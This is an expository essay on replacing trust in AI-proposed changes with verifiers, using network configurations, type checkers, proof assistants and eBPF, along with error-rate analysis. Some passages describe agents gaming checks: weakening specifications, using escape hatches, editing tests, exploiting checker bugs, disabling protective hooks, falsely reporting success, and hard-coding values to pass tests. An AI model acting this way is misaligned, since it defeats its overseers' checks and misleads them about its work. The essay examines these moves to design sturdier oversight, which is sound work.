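# Domain-specific verifiers as a substitute for trusting the model that proposes changes

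## How a verifier can stand in for trust in a model

A verifier is a program that decides by fixed rules whether a proposed change satisfies a stated requirement. Verifiers predate modern AI. Compilers check the types in a program, network engineers run analysers over router configurations before loading them, and some mathematicians use computers to check their proofs step by step. Verifiers can now also check the output of large language models, which can write a configuration, a program or a proof faster than people can review it. Nobody can yet tell from the model itself whether a particular output is right, but if a verifier examines every output, and only outputs that pass take effect, the people in charge may not need to trust the model. Vojdani (2026) describes this arrangement in the lecture slides *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, in which the language model proposes and an independent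 checker decides, and notes that someone still has to audit the specification.

### The propose-and-check loop

Suppose a company's office network connects staff, guests and a payroll server. An engineer turns the rule "guests must not reach the payroll server" into a machine-readable specification, under which no packet with a source address in the guest range may arrive at the server's address. An AI agent receives the specification and the network's current configuration. The agent can propose edits to the configuration but cannot install them.

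The agent first proposes to block web traffic from the guest range to the payroll server. The verifier works out where every possible packet would go under the edited configuration and finds one, from a guest laptop to the server's remote-login port, that still arrives. It rejects the edit and returns the packet as a counterexample, a concrete case in which the proposal violates the specification. The agent's second proposal drops every packet bound for the server, whoever sent it. No guest packet arrives any more, so the verifier accepts, and the deployment system installs the change, which locks out the payroll staff as well.

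No part of this chain malfunctioned, since the specification covered only guests and the change satisfied it. The company wanted to keep guests out and let staff keep working, but nobody wrote down the second requirement because a human colleague would have taken it for granted. The specification gap, *S* ∖ *I*, is the set of changes that satisfy the specification (*S*) but not the intent (*I*). The block on all traffic is in this gap. The agent could propose it without trying to deceive anyone, since a one-line block is about the shortest edit that passes.

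The engineer can shrink the gap by adding a second rule, that staff must be able to reach the server on its web port. The same proposal would now fail, with a staff packet as the counterexample. A change that admits staff but cuts the server off from its nightly backup would still pass.

A verifier is sound if every change it accepts satisfies the specification, and complete if it accepts every change that does. If *V* is the set of changes it accepts and *S* is the set that satisfies the specification, soundness means *V* ⊆ *S* and completeness means *S* ⊆ *V*. Neither property depends on whether the specification matches what people intended, so a sound and complete verifier would still have accepted the change that locked out the payroll staff.

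Working systems follow much the same steps. In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025), which concerns software-defined networks, the checker returns a pass flag of 0 or 1 and a report on interfaces, links between neighbouring routers and reachability. The agent turns the report into constraints for its next attempt, such as an instruction to attach a missing interface or to fix addresses or routes after a reachability failure. The report affects how soon the agent succeeds, but the loop ends successfully only when the flag is 1.

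### What leaves the trusted computing base and what stays

The trusted computing base is all the software and human judgement that must be right for a passed check to mean what people take it to mean. Having a verifier check each change the model proposes removes the model from that base. Even if the model is careless, or its training taught it to aim for passing verdicts, an accepted change will still satisfy the specification. People also don't need to rely on the model's explanations or its reports of success.

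Even with a verifier, much still has to be trusted. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write every line of code and every proof, while a human reviews only the specifications. Each artifact comes with a list of what must still be trusted. For the system as a whole, the list includes the core of the proof assistant Isabelle, several compilers and translators, the parsers that read input files, the routines that print the verdict, and the human review. Philipp also lists what an agent with an incentive to pass might try: weaken the specification until it is trivial, use an escape hatch (a language feature that tells a checker to accept something without checking it), edit the tests, exploit a bug in the checker, or report a success that no check supports.

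Most of these moves attack the gate around the verifier rather than the verifier's logic, so the gate is part of the trusted base too. Philipp's system freezes each specification after review, and a software hook blocks an implementing agent's attempts to write to the frozen file. If the system only instructed the agent to leave the file alone, it would have to trust the agent to obey. However, the protecting tools run under the agents' own operating-system account, and Philipp concedes that an agent could deliberately disable them. Philipp also notes that "[a] wrong specification can be frozen," since freezing protects a specification from changes but does not ensure that it is correct.

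The specification can take up most of the trusted base. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) set out to build the smallest useful checker for machine code from untrusted sources. They got the trusted base under 2,700 lines, of which 1,865 were specification. The property to be proved was only that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. Most of the 1,865 lines describe the processor, because a theorem about what a program does on a chip needs a definition of the chip. They also point out that the statement of the theorem must come from a trusted party, since an adversary who could choose it would substitute one that is irrelevant or doesn't constrain the program at all.

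A verifier checks a description of the world. In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, Hè (2026) separates two guarantees that are easily conflated when a check passes. The first is that the solver, the program that does the logical reasoning, correctly derives what follows from the model of the network. The second is that the model matches the real network, which rests on evidence that could have refuted the model but did not.

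### Three kinds of verifier

A network configuration analyser uses device configurations, the map of links between devices, and sometimes live routing data to model how the network would forward packets. It then checks whether stated properties hold in that model, typically that certain machines can reach each other, that no packet circles forever, and that access rules hold. It does not check anything those properties leave out, such as congestion, a damaged cable, or a router whose software departs from its manual. Errors can also enter when the analyser reads the configurations. Batfish, a widely known analyser, uses hand-written parsers to translate each vendor's configuration language, and Hè notes that a parser error becomes a silent error in every answer.

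Some network checkers test much less. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), the checker tested only whether a model's output was well-formed YANG, a language for describing network data. Only a third of the outputs were well-formed at first, and the checker's feedback fixed 87.5% of the rest within five rounds. With only that checker to help, the system produced no correct network configurations, so passing the syntax check was little evidence that the network would work. Accuracy reached 77% once the system also retrieved the relevant parts of the existing configuration and described them in plain language.

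A type checker reads a program's source text and checks whether each operation receives the kind of data it requires. In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate small Linux kernel programs from C into Rust, which has a stricter type checker. One of their examples comes from Katran, Meta's load balancer, where a programmer had typed `=` for `==`, so that a line meant to compare two values overwrote one of them. A C compiler gives at most a warning. In Rust an assignment does not produce a true-or-false value, so the faithful translation fails to compile. The type checker would still accept a comparison between the wrong two values if they had the right type. It also checks less in code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers handle raw memory, so Dasu and colleagues added a separate analysis that rejects translations with unnecessary unsafe code.

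A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, takes a formal statement and a proof, and checks whether every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". A small core program, the kernel, decides whether the proof is valid, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct within a day, which is less time than anyone would have needed to read it.

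Several independent checkers confirmed the proof of Alpöge's theorem, but people still had to check its statement. Volunteers isolated the expert-vetted version of the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The manual also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside code written to deceive, and recommends the stricter checks for them.

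### Tests and model judges

Software teams already check changes with test suites, which take less work than a verifier. A test suite runs a program on chosen cases and compares the results with the expected ones. A failed test is as good a counterexample as one from a verifier, but a pass covers only the cases tried. GraphCue's checker works partly this way, since it tests reachability between selected endpoints. In the payroll network, a suite that tries ten guest addresses would pass an edit that blocks only those ten, whereas an analyser checks the whole guest range at once.

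The difference matters more when the proposer is optimizing to pass the check. Leonardo de Moura, who leads the development of Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a C compiler built by AI agents hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. He concedes that more varied testing would probably catch this case, but argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy.

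Tests still have one advantage over verifiers, because they run the actual code. In an example from Vojdani, a verifier confirms that a function for absolute values never returns a negative number. A test then compares this verified model with Java's version on 1,000 inputs and finds one disagreement, at −2,147,483,648. Java's 32-bit integers have no positive counterpart for that number, so Java returns the negative number unchanged. The proof was correct, but only for unbounded integers. In the payroll case, too, a crude test that logs in as a member of staff would have caught the problem the analyser missed, because whoever wrote the test would have included some of the intent that nobody had written down.

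Another alternative is to have a second language model judge the change. It might well have flagged that payroll staff need the payroll server, because it can draw on general knowledge of offices that isn't in the specification. But its approvals have no soundness property, so the people in charge still have to trust a model, though a different one. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) objects that such schemes "ask a language model to certify a language model".

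A verifier can be combined with a model that acts as a judge. The prototype in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) runs fixed checks on evidence from the network and also uses a model to reject defects that those checks do not cover. If the judge can only add rejections, it cannot weaken the verifier's guarantees, though it may block good changes. If it could overrule the verifier's rejections, those guarantees would depend on trusting a model again.

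### Forerunners: code from strangers

Computer scientists worked out most of this arrangement in the 1990s, when the untrusted party was the author of a program rather than a language model. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee proposed proof-carrying code as a way for an operating system's kernel, the part with full control of the machine, to safely run code from an untrusted source. Necula developed the idea further in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

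The receiver, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver then itself computes from the code the logical formula that must hold if the code is safe, and checks that the attached proof proves it. Finding the proof may take a long time and need human help, but checking it is quick and mechanical. Such a proof is a certificate, which is evidence that comes with an answer and lets a small independent program confirm it.

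Necula contrasted safety proofs, which are about the code, with digital signatures, which establish who wrote it, and observed that even trusted people make mistakes. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, validation will usually fail, and in the few cases where it succeeds, the altered code is also safe. This is the clearest argument for ignoring who proposed the code, but "safe" here means only that the code obeys the policy. For example, someone could alter a network packet filter to discard every packet, and it could still carry a valid proof of memory safety.

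Java brought a simpler version of the idea to the public. Browsers ran small Java programs from any site a user visited. Before each program ran, a bytecode verifier checked the types in its compiled form so that the program could not, for instance, treat a number as a memory address. The trusted base was large. Appel and colleagues cite measurements of 50,000 to 200,000 lines for various Java virtual machines, and an average of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first Java-enabled browsers.

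The most widely used descendant today is the verifier for eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel to filter packets or monitor the machine. These programs run as native code with the kernel's privileges, so the kernel checks each one before accepting it. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* lists the main requirements: the program must terminate, access only the memory it is allowed to use, and never deadlock. The verifier follows the program's branches and tracks the range of values each register could hold. If a register holds a value between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, the verifier continues with two cases, 10 to 20 and 21 to 30.

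Tracking ranges takes little computation, but it loses information. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a program that writes two records back to back into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *n* bytes, and the second may use at most the remaining 800 − *n*, so the program can never write past byte 800. The verifier tracks only that *n* and 800 − *n* each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the second record might end at byte 1,600, and rejects a safe program. The verifier is therefore incomplete, and it has not always been sound. Priya (2025), in *BeePL*, cites several studies in which it admitted unsafe programs. Its error messages can also mislead a proposer that is revising a rejected program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the message marks where verification stopped, which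 may be far from where the program went wrong.

Recent projects have revived proof-carrying code to deal with the false rejections. When the range analysis fails, the kernel expresses the unproven condition as a formula, and a solver outside the kernel supplies a proof that the bad case cannot arise. The solver doesn't have to be trusted, because a small checker in the kernel examines the proof. The checker does have to be correct, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing one. Another compiler then turns the approved program into machine code, and it must also be trusted. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) warn in *eBPF Security in the Wild* that defects in it can make the machine execute something other than what the verifier approved.

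The payroll story also has real counterparts among eBPF programs. Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs in widely available programs that the eBPF verifier had accepted, and the developers have since fixed eight. Several of the programs copied stray kernel memory into data that software outside the kernel reads. Another, a networking program named BMC, returned the code 2 to let traffic pass. That code means "pass" at one point in the kernel's packet handling, but "drop" at the point where BMC was attached. The verifier accepts any integer there, so it did not catch the mistake, and BMC dropped short packets that it should have let through. Dasu and colleagues do not count most of these cases as failures of the verifier. Passing it establishes that a program meets the kernel's admission policy, which does not cover everything the program's author wanted.

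### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who recommend verifiers for AI output make one of two claims, and do not always distinguish them. The strong claim is that once an output passes the check, the reliability of the model that proposed it is irrelevant. De Moura, who has an evident stake in the matter, comes close to this claim. He argues that a few thousand lines of kernel code check every step, the AI stays outside the trust boundary, and "A proof cannot be gamed." In the same essay, he accepts that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, and that proof does not settle who should choose them.

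A passed check makes the proposing model's reliability irrelevant only for the properties the check covers. John D. Cook, in *Automation and Validation* (2025), thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than a proof assistant is to accept a false proof. He gives the example of aircraft collision-avoidance software, which he looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. Its formal guarantee assumed that two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

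The strong and weak claims have different implications wherever the specification gap contains changes that a proposer might make. For example, two agents might submit only proposals that pass the payroll check, but one usually keeps staff access intact and the other usually blocks everyone. Under the strong claim, the company has no reason to prefer either agent. Under the weak claim, it has an obvious reason to prefer the first, which the verifier cannot detect. How often accepted changes fall into the gap is partly a question of probability and partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ between networks, programs and proofs.

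## Theory: what a passed check establishes

### From the verdict to the intent

Let *I* be the set of changes that are acceptable to the people responsible, *S* the set that satisfy the specification, and *V* the set the verifier accepts. To stop trusting the proposer, a company needs *V* ⊆ *I*. A sound verifier guarantees only *V* ⊆ *S*, so the specification gap must also be empty (*S* ⊆ *I*).

The inclusion *V* ⊆ *S* itself combines two conditions, because a verifier examines a model of the network or machine and never the thing itself. If *M* is the set of changes that satisfy the specification in that model, then an accepted change is sure to be acceptable when

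*V* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *I*.

Each link can break separately. When *V* ⊆ *M* fails, the checker has a bug. For example, an analyser might mishandle a rare kind of access rule and accept an edit that, even in its own model, lets guests reach the payroll server. A proof that the checker is correct secures only this first link. When *M* ⊆ *S* fails, the model differs from reality, as when a router's software skips a rule that its manual says it applies. When *S* ⊆ *I* fails, there is a specification gap, as with the edit that locked out the payroll staff. For any wrong change that gets through, the first link to break, reading from the left, determines whether to repair the checker, the model or the specification.

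Software engineers studied the other two links long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a framework that separates requirements, specifications and domain knowledge. Zave sums up its view of requirements in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*: "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The payroll company's requirement is that certain people can do their work and others cannot see salaries. The verifier has only router configurations, so someone has to supply the facts that connect them to that requirement.

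The number of missing rules is a poor guide to how many decisions they affect. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial permission policies for AI agents' use of tools. There were 124,416 possible situations, few enough to compute the right decision in every one. Deleting a single rule changed between 2.3% and 10.1% of the decisions, depending on the rule.

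The sets also show how the strong claim differs from the weak one. If *P* is everything a particular agent would ever propose, the company is safe with that agent when *V* ∩ *P* ⊆ *I*. This can hold even if *V* contains wrong changes, as long as the agent never proposes them, but then the company's safety depends on the agent. The company is safe whatever an agent might propose exactly when *V* ⊆ *I*.

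### How often an accepted change is wrong

Where *V* ⊆ *I* fails, the next thing to know is how often a wrong change gets through. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's proposals is wrong, in the sense of falling outside *I*. A wrong proposal passes the verifier with probability *f*, and a right one with probability *t*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted change is wrong is

*pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

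Suppose a verifier passes 95% of correct proposals (*t* = 0.95) and 5% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.05). If 30% of an agent's proposals are wrong, then out of 1,000 proposals, 15 of the 300 wrong ones pass and 665 of the 700 correct ones do, so about 2% of the 680 accepted changes are wrong. If the same verifier checks 1,000 proposals from an agent that is wrong 90% of the time, 45 of the 900 wrong ones pass and 95 of the 100 correct ones do, so about 32% of the 140 accepted changes are wrong.

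In the odds form of the rule, the odds that an accepted change is wrong are the agent's contribution, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the verifier's, *f*/*t*. The verifier in the example divides the odds by 19, whichever agent proposed the change. For only 1% of accepted changes to be wrong, the company would need an *f* of about 2.2% with the better agent and about 0.1% with the worse one.

If *f* is zero, the share of wrong changes is zero for any agent that is sometimes right, and *p* affects only how long the company waits. But this holds only if *f* is zero relative to intent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classifies proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never pass a wrong answer. That is right when the question is whether a formal statement has a proof. But when the question is whether the statement expresses what a mathematician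 meant, or whether a verified program does what its users need, *f* includes every proposal in the specification gap and is rarely zero, so trust in the outcome still depends partly on the proposer.

Small error rates also add up when an agent makes many changes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each accepted step has the same probability *q* of being wrong, a chain of *n* steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At the better agent's rate of 2.2%, the chance of at least one wrong change among 50 is about 67%.

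### Retrying until something passes

Agents seldom stop at the first rejection. With the worse agent (*p* = 0.9), a single try ends in a wrong acceptance on 4.5% of tasks, in a right one on 9.5%, and in a rejection on the remaining 86%. If the agent keeps drawing fresh proposals until one passes, the rejected tasks get further chances to end either way:

| Tries allowed | Right change accepted | Wrong change accepted | Nothing accepted |
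|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 17.0% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 52.8% | 25.0% | 22.1% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 30.6% | 4.9% |
| No limit | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

In every row, 32% of accepted changes are wrong. Retrying only raises the number of tasks on which a change is accepted, and so the number on which a wrong change is accepted. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If *a* is the chance that a proposal is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted, whether right or wrong, the success rate after *N* tries is (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ). As *N* increases, this rate rises towards *a*/*s* but never exceeds it.

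Stroebl and colleagues ran the early experiment on this limit, using two sets of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each set has a small original test suite, which served as the verifier, and a much larger extended one, which served as the standard of correctness. For each task, they drew at least 200 programs per model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

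The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Several models had an accuracy ceiling below the first-try accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no number of retries could have brought them level with it. Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of wrong acceptances against the benefit of right ones. When a wrong acceptance did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted, even with no penalty for the tries themselves. Poor test suites accounted for much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The models are old by now, so the rates are dated, but the ceiling still applies.

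The table above assumes that all tasks are equally hard. When they are not, programs accepted on later tries are more likely to be wrong, because easy tasks tend to get an accepted program sooner. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they observed for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. Every right program passes, as does a quarter of the wrong ones. With these numbers, about 16% of the programs accepted on the first try are wrong. After one rejection the task is probably hard, and 42% of the programs accepted on the second try are wrong. On the third try it is 58%, so a team that loses as much from a wrong program as it gains from a right one should stop after two tries.

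Human ratings of mathematical answers show the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic checker, and had experts re-examine a sample of the passing answers. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models that graded the same kind of sample also marked a larger share wrong as attempts increased, but only 24% and 13% in the group that needed five to eight. A team that used either model to estimate its error rate would have greatly underestimated it.

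The number of rejected attempts before a change passes is evidence about that change. A deployment system that records only the final pass discards this evidence.

### Why the pass rate of wrong proposals moves

The value of *f* depends on the proposer as well as the verifier, because it is an average over the wrong proposals that a particular proposer makes, and different proposers make different mistakes. The calculation so far leaves this out by treating *f* as a fixed property of the verifier. Iyengar measured *f* for 17 models on HumanEval, again with the extended tests as the standard. The chance that a wrong program passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and the ranking by *f* almost exactly matched the ranking by ability. A plausible reason is that weak models' wrong programs often fail on any input, while a strong model's remaining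 mistakes tend to be in rare cases that a short test suite leaves out.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. They measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which, by the formula, depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on how often its wrong programs pass. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is wrong 90% of the time and the strong one 10%, and that every right program passes. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's, even though each wrong program from the strong model is twenty times likelier to pass. The strong model is safer here only because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with, since the verifier is much worse at catching the ones it does make.

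A team can partly correct the problem if its verifier gives a score. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed passing score, the larger Llama's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of the 19. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the passing score separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. A verifier that only accepts or rejects has no passing score to adjust. With either kind of verifier, a team has to measure *f* again when it changes agents.

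The rate can move much further when the agent uses the verifier's feedback to look for something that passes. Suppose that only one wrong proposal in 1,000 passes, and that the agent has a task it cannot do properly. If it submits 1,000 different wrong proposals, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If the verifier returns counterexamples, the agent needs far fewer attempts. Against the test suite that tries ten guest addresses, an agent could block each address as the suite reports it and pass on the eleventh submission, with only those ten addresses blocked. An *f* estimated from random mistakes would not reflect this risk. The agent need not intend to cheat, since an honest attempt to fix each reported failure can produce the same submissions.

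Training a model on a verifier's verdicts is a longer search of the same kind, and Arunkumar and colleagues found that models learned to exploit checkers that err towards accepting. But if *V* ⊆ *I* holds, no wrong change can pass, so the effort an agent puts into passing does no harm. This is the main theoretical advantage of a verifier over a test suite with an equally low measured *f*. For the properties in the specification, a sound verifier rejects wrong changes whether they arise by chance or an adversary searches for them.

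### When several checks help

Zhao and colleagues analyze the case in which a proposal must pass *k* checks that err independently. In the notation used here, the odds that an accepted change is wrong become *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by (*f*/*t*)ᵏ, so if one check divides the odds by 19, two divide them by 361. For the worse agent, the share of wrong changes among accepted ones falls from 32% with one check to 2.4% with two and 0.13% with three. The number of attempts per acceptance rises modestly, from about 7 with one check to about 12 with three, mainly because the extra checks reject wrong proposals that a single check would have accepted. The share of right proposals that pass falls only from 95% to about 86%.

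Nearly all of this gain depends on the checks making independent errors, and a gap in their shared specification makes them miss the same errors. Suppose that 4% of wrong proposals pass every check because the specification omits the nightly backup, and that independent errors let another 1% through each check. A second check then lowers the share of accepted changes that are wrong only from 32% to 29%. A third raises it slightly, to 30%, because it has almost no independent errors left to catch and still rejects some correct proposals. Comparing two network analysers that check the same specification can expose bugs in either one, but both will miss any fault the specification doesn't cover.

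Language models that act as judges also share errors. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight such judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls was no improvement, since it raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the nine-call vote helped, cutting acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the upper limit on success exactly when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. A team has to measure this on its own tasks, because the number of judges does not determine whether voting helps.

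Repeating a check on the same proposal helps only if the check involves chance, because a deterministic verifier returns the same verdict every time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating a check from drawing new proposals. If a randomised checker's probability of being right is sufficiently above 1/2 on each run, the majority verdict of *N* independent runs on one proposal is wrong with probability at most e^(−*N*/18). Drawing new proposals until one passes makes an error more likely, because the checker has more chances to err.

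The best checks to stack are therefore those that rely on different knowledge, such as the payroll network's analyser and the test that logs in as a member of staff, because few wrong changes would pass both.

### What no verifier can decide

Even with a perfect specification, a verifier has limits. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

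The proof rests on the halting problem: Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether a program will ever send a message over the network. To find out whether some program *A* stops, one could write a second program that runs *A* with its network access removed and then sends a message. The second program sends a message if and only if *A* stops, so the verifier would solve the halting problem. Much the same construction works for other behavioural properties. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but they have far too many possible states for that to help in practice.

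A verifier for such a property in a general-purpose language therefore cannot be sound, complete and certain to finish all at once. Its designers have to give up one of these or narrow the language, and most tools combine these options. One option is to give up completeness and reject some good changes. A type checker does this by deciding a property of the program's text, which Rice's theorem does not cover. The property is chosen so that every program that has it also behaves well, but some well-behaved programs lack it and are rejected. The eBPF verifier's range analysis rejects some safe programs for a similar reason.

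Another option is to restrict what the proposer can write. The eBPF verifier also does this by requiring programs to terminate. Network configurations are even more restricted. If the forwarding rules and the number of bits in a packet's header are fixed, there are finitely many cases, and an analyser can cover them in groups.

The last option is to let the verifier run out of time. SMT solvers, which look for values that satisfy a logical formula, often finish in seconds but may run indefinitely on some formulas. To stay sound, the gate around the verifier must treat "no answer" as a rejection. With a proof assistant, the agent proposing the change does the open-ended search for a proof, and the kernel only checks the finished proof. A correct change still fails if the agent cannot find a proof for it.

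Rice's theorem never forces a verifier to accept a wrong change, because the verifier can always reject it. The theorem is a reason to expect delays and false rejections, but it doesn't make a pass less reliable. Test suites, by contrast, can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026, *Honesty Is a Race*).

Stroebl and colleagues argue that false rejections, including timeouts, matter less than false passes because the agent can try again. This holds when *f* is zero. Otherwise, the odds that an accepted change is wrong are proportional to *f*/*t*, so for a given *f*, rejecting more good changes makes each acceptance less trustworthy. If *t* falls from 0.95 to 0.475 and *f* stays at 0.05, the share of wrong changes among those accepted from the worse agent rises from 32% to 49%. Making a verifier stricter therefore protects people only if it reduces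 *f* by at least the same proportion as *t*.

### Properties of one run and of several

Some requirements are also hard to check because no single run of a system can violate them. By contrast, one run can violate the rule "No guest packet reaches the payroll server," since a single packet that arrives is enough. Suppose the company also wants guests to learn nothing about payroll, and the server shows visitors a "busy" page while it processes salaries. Each run looks harmless on its own, whether or not a guest sees the page. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret activity and finding that the guest saw different things.

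*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. It represents a run as a trace, which is a sequence of states, and a system as the set of all its traces. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces the system has. The standard example from security is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

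This matters for agents that edit existing systems, because an edit that only removes possible behaviours can break secrecy. Such an edit can never break an ordinary property, because if every trace was permitted before, the remaining ones still are. Clarkson and Schneider show how secrecy can fail with the example of a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If an edit removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. A verifier that accepts every edit that only narrows a system's behaviour would accept this one.

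Verifiers can check many such requirements by examining several runs together. For noninterference, *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes the usual method, self-composition. The verifier combines two copies of the system into one, keeping their variables separate. It gives both copies the same public inputs but possibly different secrets, and checks that their public outputs always match. This turns a hyperproperty of the original system into an ordinary property of the combined one. A counterexample is then a pair of runs, which an agent can still use to revise its proposal.

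The method stops working when a requirement is that some further run must exist. Generalised noninterference, a version for systems that make arbitrary choices, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of the first with everything the public sees in the second. No finite collection of observed runs can refute this, because the third run might exist without having been observed. A verifier therefore has to reason about the whole system, and it has no short counterexample to return to the agent.

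*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys how much computation it takes to check systems with finitely many states against requirements written in HyperLTL, a logic that can refer to several runs at once. Checking is always possible in principle. Requirements about all pairs of runs are comparatively easy to check, those of the form "for all runs there exists another" are much harder, and each further switch between "for all" and "there exists" adds another exponential to the computation needed. Finkbeiner also reports that no algorithm can always tell whether any system could satisfy a given "for all runs there exists another" requirement, so a team may be unable to find out that its own rules contradict each other.

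Designers often avoid these difficulties by replacing secrecy with a stricter rule about single runs. Clarkson and Schneider's examples of ordinary properties include a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. A verifier can check this rule one run at a time, and a program that obeys it cannot send out a file's contents. The rule also rejects every program that reads its settings from a file before connecting to anything.

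## Experiments with agents that repair network configurations

Networks suit the use of a verifier in place of trust in a model, because a verifier can cover every possible packet and the most common rules, about which machines may reach which others, look simple to write down. In experiments, AI agents do less damage with a verifier than without one, but the verifier's model of the routers is often incomplete, and operators' requests are often ambiguous.

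### How Batfish checks a configuration

Several of these experiments use Batfish. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, by its developers Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), describes four stages. Batfish first translates every router's configuration file from the vendor's language into a common format. It then simulates the routing protocols, in which routers announce to one another which addresses they can reach and how good each route is. The simulation runs until nothing changes, which gives each router a forwarding table that lists where it sends packets for each range of addresses. In the third stage, Batfish checks the operator's rules against these tables. If a rule fails, the last stage produces an example packet and lists the table entries and filters that applied to it along its path.

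The third stage handles packets in sets. To check that guests cannot reach the payroll server, Batfish starts with the set of all packets from the guest range, at the port where guests connect. It moves this set along every link, keeping only the packets that the forwarding table and filters let through, and at each router it merges the sets that arrive by different paths. Once the sets stop growing, the set at the server's port contains every guest packet that can reach the server. If that set is empty, the rule holds. Otherwise, any packet in it is a counterexample.

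To check a waypoint rule, such as "all traffic from the internet to the web server must pass through the firewall", Batfish tracks one extra bit per packet. It sets the bit to 1 at the firewall and looks for packets that arrive at the server with the bit still at 0.

The sets are too large to list, so Batfish stores each one as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one header bit at a time and merges identical branches. With this method, a laptop can load a network of 2,735 devices, compute its nearly 16 million routes and answer 100 reachability queries within five minutes.

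Human engineers already use Batfish in a propose-and-check loop. One engineer planned to change how a network connected to its provider and expected to edit two routers, but found after several rounds of checking that ten needed changes.

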